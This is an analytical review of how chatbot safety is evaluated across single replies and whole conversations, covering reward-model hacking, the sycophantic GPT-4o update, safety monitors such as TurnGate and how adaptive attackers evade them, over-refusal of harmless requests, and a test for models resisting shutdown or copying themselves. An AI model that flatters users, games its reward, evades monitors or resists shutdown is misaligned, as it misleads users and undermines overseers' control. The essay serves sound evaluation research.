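Another option is to score each reply with its history and average the scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a reward model used this way remained easy to game, and that the chatbot exploited the same patterns as when it was trained on one reply at a time. The paper proposes a changing list of penalties. A judge checks every reply against the list but applies each penalty at most once per conversation, so a chatbot that flatters the user ten times loses no more than one that does so once.

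Longer material is also harder to judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested reward models and LLM judges on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. LLM judges became much less accurate at choosing the better of two records as length increased, and their accuracy collapsed beyond 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Few chats are that long, but one person's chats over several weeks could add up to that length.

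### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

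The GPT‑4o update introduced a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to individual replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

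A small bias in ratings can have a large effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's views, and that training can amplify this bias once the reward model has learned it. Under the reward formula, if raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, its score is 0.2 higher, other things being equal. Developers usually add a penalty to limit how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time.

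It is less certain that feedback on single messages caused this failure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence on amplified sycophancy, including OpenAI's, as mostly observational. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

A better test of single replies might also have caught the problem, since flattery is often obvious in one message. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy. It tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

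OpenAI later said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Based on Liang and colleagues' findings on shoppers, this should help if users rate advice after experiencing its consequences.

### How much a safety classifier reads

Some classifiers judge less than a full reply. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that checks the user's message and then each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply as the chatbot produces it, so that the application can stop an unsafe reply partway through. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tests such classifiers and counts a reply as unsafe if the classifier flags it at any point. This applies the worst-reply rule to tokens, so long replies have more chances to be flagged by mistake. The classifier also has to judge incomplete sentences, such as "You could stop taking it tonight", which might continue with "but that would be dangerous".

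Another version of Qwen3Guard classifies text only once it is complete. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), it takes either a user's message or a chatbot's reply and returns a safety label and a category of harm. For replies, it also reports whether the chatbot refused. A classifier given only the latest message, or only the input and output, misses the same things as a human rater given the same text.

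*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) has a language model classify an entire conversation using detailed written definitions of harm. The combined label is positive if either the user's intent or the content is harmful, so a conversation can be positive even if the chatbot refused every request. These labels help find people who misuse a product, but counting them would exaggerate how often the chatbot failed.

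Harmful conversations are also rare in ordinary use. The same paper gives a base rate of 0.88% for harassment. At that rate, if a classifier caught 90% of harassment and wrongly flagged 5% of everything else, about 86% of the conversations it flagged would not be harassment.

Accumulating evidence across turns doesn't always change the decision. *HRGuard*, the test of relationship manipulation, compared triggers based on the latest turn, a cumulative score, or both, and found that they behaved similarly at the settings tried. With most models, the trigger usually fired at the second turn, when there was little history to accumulate.

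*Conf-Guard* (2026) aims to stop a conversation before the first unacceptable reply reaches the user, with a probability that the developer chooses in advance. Such guarantees, called conformal, come from setting the alarm threshold on example conversations with known stopping points. They generally hold only if new conversations resemble the examples, so an attacker with new tactics can undermine them. Stopping every conversation at the start would meet the guarantee too, so developers also need to know how many harmless conversations *Conf-Guard* interrupts.

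### The earliest reply that makes harm possible

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers users who spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions. Each answer may be harmless by itself, but together they eventually give the user enough information to act. The paper proposes a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the latest question and the chatbot's draft reply, then delivers or blocks the draft.

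The monitor tries to find the earliest reply that would complete the information needed for a harmful goal *g*:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1

Here *x*ₜ is the conversation up to and including draft reply *t*. Suff equals 1 if the information in *x*ₜ would be enough for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 otherwise. If Suff never equals 1, *t*\* is infinite. If the fourth reply would supply the last missing piece of information, blocking the second is premature and blocking the fifth is too late. Had the chatbot kept its fourth reply general, the same questions might never have produced enough information. The monitor therefore decides whether to block a single reply by judging the whole conversation.

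Shen and colleagues built 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, with similar technical vocabulary in both sets. They trained a small model, TurnGate, to find the critical reply, and compared it with other monitors on conversations held back from training:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the critical reply |
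|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Small model trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| Small model trained on reply labels | 93.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
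| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard received the history, the question and the draft reply, yet missed most of the harmful conversations. More context evidently doesn't ensure that a classifier will assess the conversation as a whole. GPT-5.2 detected more when it received only the user's messages, although its instructions were different and it blocked twice as many harmless conversations.

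Shen and colleagues conclude that training needs labels for the critical reply because whole-conversation labels are too coarse. Their results only partly support this. On a combined measure that gives partial credit for early blocks, plain training on reply labels scored 0.36, compared with 0.57 for whole-conversation labels. Reply labels scored higher only after the researchers gave more weight to the most consequential decisions (0.61). Adding reinforcement learning to produce TurnGate then raised the score to 0.70. Training on whole-conversation labels also led to the fewest misses in the table, but it blocked 39% of harmless conversations. That rate might be acceptable for a system guarding against catastrophic misuse, but hardly for an ordinary chatbot.

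TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. It did less well against simulated attackers who could go back and try another route after being blocked. They succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of five attempts and in nearly 68% after five rounds.

The researchers knew each attacker's goal because they had assigned it, and an automated evaluator decided when the information was sufficient. In real use, the monitor has to infer the goal from the conversation. The definition also suits technical instructions, which can be complete or incomplete, better than it suits the medicine conversation. That user could have stopped taking the medicine at any time, and the sixth reply gave approval.

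## Benchmark experiments: one prompt against many turns

A benchmark gives many models the same test so that people can compare the results. AILuminate 1.0, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, sent each model single prompts and scored each reply. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, gives the model a conversation about health that ends with a user's message. It scores only the next reply, against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation.

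Other benchmarks score more of the conversation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) averages refusals by Beam, a model anyone can download, over the turns of a conversation. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) present CarryOnBench, which follows users who have to explain a harmless request that sounded harmful. *CompanionSafe* gives one verdict to a whole dialogue with an AI companion.

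The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark also evaluates whole conversations. It tests whether chatbots encourage people with grievances towards violent extremism. Jankowicz (2026) interviewed the foundation's Mackenzie Rice in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* An earlier post by Windeler and Rice, *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, appears to describe the same benchmark before it had a name.

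| Benchmark | Input | What the judge reads | Scored unit | How scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0 | One prompt | The prompt and reply | The reply | Share of replies that break the rules, graded against reference models |
| HealthBench | A written conversation | The conversation and reply | The last reply | Share of possible points, averaged over conversations |
| Reflection AI | Human-written conversations | The reply and, it seems, the earlier turns | Each reply | Average over turns and types of harm |
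| CarryOnBench | A request and scripted follow-ups | One request and one reply for harm; the reply alone for usefulness | Each reply | Anything useful counts once; the worst reply sets the harm score |
| *CompanionSafe* | A dialogue with a simulated user | The whole dialogue | The whole dialogue | One unsafe reply fails the dialogue |
| Elevate | A conversation with a simulated user | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | A majority of judges decides |

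Averaged over turns and types of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reporting both makes sense because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. But the refusal rate doesn't show how many conversations contained a harmful answer. Each conversation had three harmful requests, so the share of conversations with a harmful answer could be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

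Reflection AI uses a larger unit to test for a different risk, that Beam would resist being shut down or tamper with its own evaluation. A second model simulates Beam's tools for up to 60 turns, then scores the full transcript from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as a violation. The testers drop transcripts in which the model never reached the point where it could have misbehaved, which gives the kind of denominator Schegloff asked for. Even so, several other models scored zero in one scenario only because they hadn't noticed that a shutdown would cut their work short, and so had no reason to copy themselves elsewhere.

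Elevate combines verdicts across judges. Rice told Jankowicz that the Foundation didn't require a unanimous verdict because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable when someone is airing a grievance rather than planning an attack. The rule matters most for borderline conversations. Suppose three judges each independently have a 40% chance of failing one. At least one will fail it 78% of the time, a majority 35% of the time, and all three 6% of the time. A majority verdict also makes a 2–1 vote look the same as a 3–0 vote, so it would help to publish the votes.

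In some of Elevate's scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot passes if it recognises the risk and declines to give a full answer. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it. A verdict on the whole conversation suits the grievance scenarios better, because escalation can build gradually.

### Fixed histories and simulated users

A tester who wants more than one turn has to decide who writes the rest of the conversation. With a fixed history, as in HealthBench, the user's and chatbot's earlier turns are set in advance, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Every model therefore responds to the same text, and the tester has to generate only one new reply per conversation.

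The drawback is that the model might never have got into that conversation. If testers gave a model the first five exchanges of the medicine conversation, they would learn whether it approves the plan to stop, but not how often it would have encouraged a user that far. A more careful model might have asked about sleep in the second exchange.

A simulated user is a second language model that reads each of the chatbot's replies and writes the next message. The chatbot has to deal with the consequences of its own replies, but each chatbot has a different conversation, and the results also depend on how the simulated user behaves. In *CompanionSafe*, the simulated user receives a persona, a scenario and a specific kind of misbehaviour to provoke, and is told to keep pressing if the chatbot deflects. The chatbot sees only its character description and the dialogue.

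The researchers tried four language models in the user's role, with three chatbots and the same 130 settings. The share of unsafe dialogues ranged from 5.1% when GPT-4o mini played the user to 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Changing the judge had a smaller effect, with rates between 13.7% and 18.7%. They chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for the main experiment because it provoked the most failures. This choice helps find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would encounter.

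The choice of simulated user may change which chatbot looks safer. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the simulated user, GPT-5.6 Luna failed as a chatbot in 3.1% of dialogues and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 7.0%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the simulated user, the order reversed: GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 6.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 6.2%. Each rate reflects at most nine failed dialogues, so the reversal could easily be chance.

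In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance shared alongside a grant programme, Anthropic asks researchers to say how their simulated users may differ from real ones and to check them against real use where possible. It also lists testing only single-turn conversations among the common faults. Reflection AI ran a related check, counting how often Beam remarked that it was in a test. Outside the jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), Beam did so about as often on the company's safety conversations as on prompts from ordinary use, though a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

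### How CarryOnBench works

CarryOnBench gives every model it tests the same sequence of user moves, but the wording varies. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes each move as a message that fits the conversation so far.

Zheng and colleagues started with 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, gets a refusal, and then explains that they are taking a marketing course. The requests and purposes come from CASE-Bench, the test in which people judged requests together with a description of the situation.

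The user's moves come from a theory of exchange structure by the linguists Martin and Rose. An *exchange* in this theory lasts until one speaker has resolved what another wanted, so it can run over many messages. It is closer to a sequence in conversation analysis than to what evaluators call an exchange. A refusal leaves the exchange unresolved, and the user then has seven possible moves. In three of them, the user clarifies by explaining the purpose, asking again with the purpose made clear, or turning to a related topic that serves the same purpose. In two, the user challenges the refusal without adding information, by complaining about it or rewording the request. The last two, "I see, okay" and "Hmm, let me think", add nothing.

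For each request, Zheng and colleagues sampled three sequences of moves at each of five lengths, and two of the three contained at least one clarification. This gave 5,970 conversations, which they ran with each of 14 models, for a total of about 83,600. They describe the lengths as 4 to 12 turns, but 23,880 replies over 5,970 conversations is an average of four replies each. They are evidently counting messages from both sides, so the conversations contain two to six exchanges.

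People read a sample of the simulated messages, and a majority rated 82% of them natural. This is weak evidence of realism, because the raters agreed barely more than they would by chance.

To measure usefulness, the researchers wrote a checklist for each request of what a user with the innocent purpose would need to know. The lists average 18 items, such as whether the reply explains a particular law. An LLM judge decides separately for each reply and item. The scores are:

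usefulness of reply *t* = items that reply *t* covers ÷ all items

usefulness of the conversation = items that at least one reply covers ÷ all items

The second formula is a *union* rule. If one reply covers items 1 to 3 of an 18-item list and the next covers items 3 to 8, the conversation has covered eight items, or 44%, because item 3 counts only once.

For harm, another judge marks each reply from 1 to 5, and 4 or more means harmful. The conversation takes the mark of its worst reply. (The caption to the judge's instructions says that it takes the average. The results fit the worst-reply rule, because the conversations with clarification average 3.2 while replies at any one point in them never average more than about 2.6.)

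### What changed after the first reply

The models' first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of what the user needed. Over a conversation with clarification, the figure rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. Averaging Zheng and colleagues' results over the 14 models gives this comparison:

| What the test scores | Usefulness | Harm, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 24% | 1.7 |
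| Single reply, purpose stated at the start | 53% | 2.1 |
| Whole conversation without clarification | 35% | 2.4 |
| Whole conversation with clarification | 60% | 3.2 |

Neither conversation score can fall as replies accumulate, so part of each increase is automatic. For usefulness, that part might be about 11 points, which is the increase in conversations that had just as many replies but no clarification. Clarification added another 25 points. The content of users' messages evidently mattered far more than the number of turns. In a statistical model that held the first reply's usefulness constant, each clarifying message added 10.3 points, while an extra turn added about 0.1.

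Zheng and colleagues report that 13 of the 14 models gave more useful information over a clarified conversation than in a single reply to a user who stated the purpose at the start. They take this as evidence that accumulated context works better than explaining everything at once. A simpler explanation is that the union rule compares the combined content of two to six replies with the content of one. After a clarification, each reply covered only about 31 to 33% of the checklist, compared with 53% for the single reply. Averaging the replies or scoring only the last one would therefore favour the single reply. Neither of these rules is quite fair to the chatbot, because a good follow-up answer doesn't need to repeat the first. But a user with limited patience would do better to explain the purpose at once.

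The paper also concludes that a model's first reply doesn't predict how it will do later. This seems too strong for usefulness, where the correlation between the models' rankings on the first reply and over the clarified conversation is 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). There were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which came last on the first reply, at 10.5%, but then reached 52.5% and overtook four models. For harm the correlation is lower, at about 0.63. Qwen3-Next-80B was among the safer models at first, with a score of 1.5, but its conversations averaged 3.9. A one-prompt test would not have distinguished it from Claude Haiku 4.5, which also started at 1.5 but rose only to 2.1.

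When users explained their purpose, the next reply was 16.4 points more useful than the model's average. Asking again with the purpose made clear added 14.9 points. Explaining the purpose raised harm by 0.32, compared with 0.84 for asking again. Challenging the refusal lowered usefulness by 7.1 points without lowering harm.

Replies to "I see, okay" were 16.1 points less useful than average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat a user who pauses as more suspicious than one who argues. A conversation analyst would probably say that a user who says "okay" isn't asking for anything, so a short reply with no new information is normal. Scoring such a reply against the full checklist penalizes it for omitting information that the user's turn didn't call for.

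### Why early refusals gave no lasting protection

The researchers divided conversations into three groups by how useful the first reply was. A reply that covered nothing on the checklist counted as a hard refusal. With clarification, all three groups finished with average harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3, so the conversations that began with a refusal ended up about as harmful as the others.

The worst-reply rule explains part of this. Once a later reply scores 3, a first reply that scored 1 has no effect on the result. The simulated user also always follows a refusal with an explanation, which the models tend to answer. A real user who left at the refusal would have received nothing harmful or useful.

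A tester may still learn something from a safe first reply. The three groups differ in how useful the first reply was, and an unhelpful reply isn't always safe. When the researchers used the first reply's harm score as the predictor, each extra point was associated with 0.56 points more harm over the whole conversation. Part of that link is automatic, because a harmful first reply sets a minimum for the worst reply's score.

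Missing context may also have affected the harm scores. The judge's instructions have space for one user request and one reply, with no separate place for the conversation. If the request is the original one, the judge could score good help given to a marketing student as help with impersonation, and would do so more often as the chatbot became more useful. Rescoring some of the conversations with the user's explanation included would show how much this affects the scores.

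Every user in CarryOnBench is honest by design. But someone who wants to impersonate a celebrity can also claim to be taking a course. The benchmark therefore measures how readily models accept an innocent explanation, and a high score could come from good judgement or from gullibility.

### Whether length adds more than extra chances

*CompanionSafe* varies conversation length directly. Its researchers built 1,300 settings, each with a persona, a companion character suited to that persona, and a scenario. For each of ten chatbots, they ran four separate dialogues in every setting, lasting one, three, five and seven turns. The researchers told the judge that a later safe reply doesn't cancel an earlier unsafe one.

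Extra replies alone raise the failure rate under this rule, so the repeated-chance formula serves as a baseline. If the measured rate is higher, something about the conversation's length is making the replies worse.

| Turns | Unsafe dialogues | Formula applied to the average rate | Formula applied to each chatbot, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
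| 5 | 25.1% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 51.4% | 43.7% |

The rate nearly tripled between one turn and seven but stayed well below the baseline. Only one chatbot, MiniMax-M3, exceeded its predicted rate, with 18.5% at seven turns against a predicted 17.0%, and chance could explain a gap that small.

The shortfall probably arises because failures cluster in the same dialogues, as they did in Jamil and Schmitt's medical tests. This clustering could also hide a real decline, since the overall failure rate might stay below the formula's prediction even if a chatbot got slightly worse with each turn in the difficult settings.

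Among seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, the judge placed the first unsafe reply at turn one in 16%, at turns two or three in 40%, at turns four or five in 28%, and at turns six or seven in 16%. Of the dialogues still safe at each stage, about 4.6% failed at turn one, 6.1% per turn at turns two and three, 4.7% per turn at turns four and five, and 3.0% per turn at the last two. The chance of a first failure therefore rose slightly after the first turn and then fell.

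In the one-turn dialogues, 9.8% of first replies were unsafe, but only 4.6% of the seven-turn dialogues had their first failure in the first reply. The simulated user's printed instructions don't mention how long the dialogue will be, so first replies should have been unsafe equally often. The judge has to quote evidence, and may have quoted only the clearest failure and passed over a milder one at the start. Or a doubtful first reply may have looked better once the judge had read what followed, which would mean the one-turn and seven-turn dialogues were judged by different standards.

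Under the second explanation, the formula would start from 4.6% and predict that 28.2% of seven-turn dialogues would be unsafe, almost exactly the observed 28.1%. Neither starting rate suggests that length added more than extra chances to fail.

The longer test is still useful, because a user who talks to a companion for seven turns faces those extra chances of an unsafe reply, and 84% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues looked safe at the first reply. Knowing where a dialogue first becomes unsafe also helps in training classifiers. When the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues cut off at the first unsafe reply, it wrongly flagged 27% of safe examples, compared with 46% for a version trained on whole dialogues.

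For two of the chatbots, the failure rate fell slightly between five and seven turns. This could happen by chance because the researchers generated new dialogues for each length. If they had extended the same dialogues, the rate could not have fallen under the worst-reply rule. The researchers also excluded the 1.6% of dialogues that the safety filter on the simulated user stopped early. These were more common at seven turns, but even if all the excluded seven-turn dialogues had been unsafe, the seven-turn rate would have risen only from 28.1% to about 29.6%.

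Safety results can be much worse when an adversary keeps pushing. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that the share of safe replies from three models fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the 51st.

### Cost and sample size

Conversations cost more to test than single prompts, so testers usually run fewer of them. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn evaluation and at least 1,000 for a simpler single-turn one. The usual 95% margin of error for a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent items is

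margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for 100 items and 2 points for 1,000. A tester couldn't reliably tell a chatbot that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 15% with 100 conversations each, but could with 1,000 prompts each. Rare failures are even harder to measure, since a chatbot that passes all 100 conversations could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

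The two minimums require the chatbot to write similar amounts, since 100 conversations of ten exchanges also contain 1,000 replies. But the chatbot rereads the history before each reply, so it reads 100 messages over a ten-exchange conversation, compared with one for a single prompt. If all messages are equally long, the multi-turn test therefore requires ten times as much reading, although software can store and reuse much of that work. The simulated user adds its own reading and writing.

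Scoring each reply separately doesn't turn 100 conversations into 1,000 independent items. Replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, and this raises the variance by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of replies per conversation and *r* is how strongly their results correlate. If *r* is 0.3, ten replies per conversation give a factor of 3.7. The 1,000 replies are then worth about 270 independent ones, and the margin at a 10% failure rate is about 3.6 points.

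The same problem affects CarryOnBench, whose 5,970 conversations come from 398 requests. Fifteen conversations about one request provide a lot of information about that request but less about requests in general. *CompanionSafe* has 1,300 separate settings, enough for a margin of about 2.5 points on a failure rate of 28%. But it divides them equally among 13 types of harm, so a failure rate for one type at one length is based on 100 dialogues, and the margin is back to 6 points or more.

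Anthropic also recommends running each item several times and averaging the scores. This reduces the effect of variation between runs of the same item, but it can't make up for having too few items. With a fixed budget, a tester who wants an accurate failure rate for each type of harm should generally add new scenarios before adding repeats or extra turns. Extra turns are worth adding when the failure needs time to develop, such as when a user explains, persists or gradually talks themselves into a plan.

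## Rescoring experiments: the same conversation judged at several units

Rescoring experiments take transcripts that were scored at one unit and score them again at another, so any change in the result comes from the scoring. Comparing two benchmarks that score different units reveals little about the effect of the unit, because the benchmarks usually also differ in their prompts, their simulated users and the models they test.

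SIM-VAIL, a mental health test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, comes close to this design. They combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as mania and depression, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations and 6,329 exchanges. They instructed the language model playing the user to stay in character and draw out unsafe replies, so the scores describe how chatbots behave under that pressure, not in ordinary use.

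One LLM judge scored every conversation as a whole, from 1 to 10, for how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was. Another scored every exchange on the same scale. The second judge did not see the earlier exchanges and was a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5), so a difference between the two sets of scores could come from the unit, the context or the judge model.

### Similar rankings, different failure rates

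The average of a conversation's exchange scores correlated with its whole-conversation score at 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When two different models judged whole conversations, their overall risk scores correlated at 0.91, so changing the unit, the context and the judge together changed the ranking only slightly more than changing the judge alone.

Part of this agreement comes from how much the chatbots differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, while Grok 4 behaved badly with most kinds of user. Almost any judge would rank those two correctly, whichever unit it scored. The correlation would probably be lower among conversations with a single chatbot.

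A rank correlation also describes only the order of the conversations, while a failure rate depends on how many cross a cut-off. Suppose five conversations have average exchange scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and whole-conversation scores of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 1. But if a score of 7 or higher counts as a failure, none of the conversations fails on its average exchange score and three fail on their whole-conversation scores.

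SIM-VAIL's own figures contain a gap of this kind. At least 518 of the 810 conversations, or 64%, included an exchange that scored 7 or more. The whole-conversation scores were lower. For 766 of the conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues give figures that imply an average of about 4.3. Since the lowest possible score is 1, the share *p* of those conversations that scored 7 or more has to satisfy

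1 × (1 − *p*) + 7 × *p* ≤ 4.3

so *p* is at most 55%. Even if the other 44 conversations all scored 7 or more, the share for the full set would stay below 60%. A tester who fails a conversation for its worst exchange would thus report a failure rate of at least 64%, and a tester who applies the same cut-off to the whole-conversation score would report less than 60%. The real gap is probably much wider, because *p* reaches 55% only if every conversation scored exactly 1 or exactly 7.

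### How concern can rise while the averages agree

Exchange scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. This is compatible with the high correlation, which uses each conversation's average exchange score and so ignores the order of the exchanges. Reversing the exchange scores within every conversation would turn the rise into a fall but leave the averages, and therefore the correlation, unchanged.

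More surprisingly, a judge who saw one exchange at a time came close to a judge who read everything. The rewriting experiment helps explain this, since replacing the first seriously concerning reply made the next five replies less concerning. Unlike the exchange judge, the chatbot had the whole history in front of it. If an early bad reply makes a later one worse, a judge can see the worse wording without knowing its cause. Exchange scores therefore include some of the effect of the history, but only when that effect shows in the wording, which it doesn't in a reply like "Yes, that makes sense".

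In a companion experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues instead wrote a calmer version of the user message immediately before the concerning reply, then had the chatbot answer again. Judging from their test statistics, this lowered the concern score by about 1.7 standard deviations, while rewriting a chatbot reply lowered the score of the next one by about 0.4. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the chatbot's earlier reply was one step further from the scored reply than the user's message was. But it suggests that some of the rise in concern came from simulated users pressing harder as they went along, and not only from chatbots becoming less careful.

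### Where the conversation stops

The conversations ran for up to ten exchanges, but the model playing the user could end one earlier if it judged that the chatbot had failed or that the test was complete. These early endings complicate averaging the scores at each exchange. Suppose conversation A scores 2, 4 and 8 and then stops, while conversation B scores 2 in each of five exchanges. Averaging only the conversations still running gives 2, 3, 5, 2 and 2. The average falls after the third exchange only because A, the worse conversation, has dropped out. Carrying A's last score forward gives 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5, which assumes the chatbot would have kept behaving just as badly.

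Weilnhammer and colleagues carried each conversation's last score forward when they sorted conversations into typical patterns, and they may have done the same when they tested whether concern rose. They report 7,289 degrees of freedom for that test. This number should be smaller than the number of scores, but there were only 6,329 exchanges. Ten scores for each of 810 conversations would make 8,100, and subtracting one for each conversation and one for the trend leaves exactly 7,289. If so, the later part of the curve partly repeats the scores at which conversations ended.

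To check whether early stopping mattered, the researchers continued the 766 conversations that had stopped early until each had ten exchanges. The average whole-conversation score rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same pattern, so stopping probably did not create the overall result. The simulated user also did not always stop at the first failure. At least 518 conversations continued after an exchange that scored 7 or more, and many conversations with the safest chatbot ended early although nothing had gone wrong. A test that ended every conversation at its first failure would distort the curve much more and could never show a chatbot recovering.

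### What an average of 6.76 contained

In early 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and many users complained that the newer models lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each ten messages long, and every model went through each script five times. An LLM judge that had read the conversation so far scored each reply on six measures. The models' empathy scores were nearly the same. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

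In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 out of 10 for crisis detection over this conversation, which looks mediocre but not alarming. But its second and third replies, written while the teenager was disclosing the self-harm, averaged only 3.6. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. Scores generally recovered in the last three replies of a script, when the user was calming down, and those easier replies raised the conversation's average.

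The 3.6 is an average over five runs. GPT-4o missed the crisis in two of them, so the figure combines bad failures with better runs. In some other scripts the user shows no sign of crisis at first, so every model starts with a 10 for crisis detection. Schegloff's point about denominators applies to those tens, which raise a model's average without showing that it can recognise a crisis.

The lowest point of a curve also needs some caution, because the lowest of ten noisy averages is low partly by chance. The five runs had a standard deviation of 3.3 at that point, so the average has a standard error of about 1.5. If GPT-4o's true score had been 6.76 for every reply, with the same spread throughout, the lowest of the ten averages would still typically be about 4.5. The dip is probably real, since it covers two neighbouring replies and falls where a clinician would expect trouble, but five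 runs are too few to establish how deep it is. No clinician checked the judge's scores, and one of the two researchers founded the company that owns the scoring software.

Keeman and Keeman suggest reporting *trough duration*, the number of unsafe replies in a row before the model recovers. This would distinguish a single slip from a long failure with the same lowest score, but the duration depends heavily on the cut-off. In a script where the user uses guilt to get medical advice, Keeman and Keeman give o4-mini's trough as five replies when they describe scores between 3 and 4, and as seven when they count every score at or below 5.

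This is consistent with SIM-VAIL's correlation of 0.87. Conversation averages can rank chatbots in nearly the right order and still fail to show that one of them did worst when a teenager most needed help.

### Agreement on whether, disagreement on when

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested safety software that works alongside a chatbot. The software assesses each user message, rather than the chatbot's reply, in the context of the earlier conversation. If it detects a risk of self-harm or harm to others, it gives the chatbot a crisis protocol to follow.

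Five psychologists marked where risk appeared in 662 simulated conversations. A message counted as risky if at least one psychologist marked it, and a conversation counted as risky if it contained a risky message. The software's results below come from the 400 conversations where it was switched on, and the agreement figures come from all 662.

| | Whole conversations | Single messages |
|---|---|---|
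| Risky cases that the software caught | 92% | 57% |
| Safe cases that it left alone | 85% | 96% |
| Agreement among psychologists (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Agreement among psychologists (Gwet's AC1) | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Timing explains much of the difference between 92% and 57%. In the 264 risky conversations, the software raised its first alarm at the same message as the psychologists in 146 cases, earlier in 5, later in 92, and apparently never in the remaining 21. When the conversation is the unit, an alarm that comes three messages late still counts as a success, even though the chatbot has by then answered a person at risk three times without the protocol. Scoring whole conversations also lowers the share of safe cases that the software left alone, from 96% to 85%, because a single false alarm makes a safe conversation count as a failure.

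The psychologists also found timing difficult. When at least two of them saw risk in a conversation, they chose the same starting message 61% of the time and came within one message of each other 75% of the time. Areias and colleagues consider this disagreement inherent in the task, and ask whether missing the risk altogether matters more than agreeing on its exact timing. That priority is reasonable when a tester only wants to know whether software notices risk, but less convincing for software that is supposed to intervene, because 55 of the late alarms came at least two messages after the psychologists had seen the risk.

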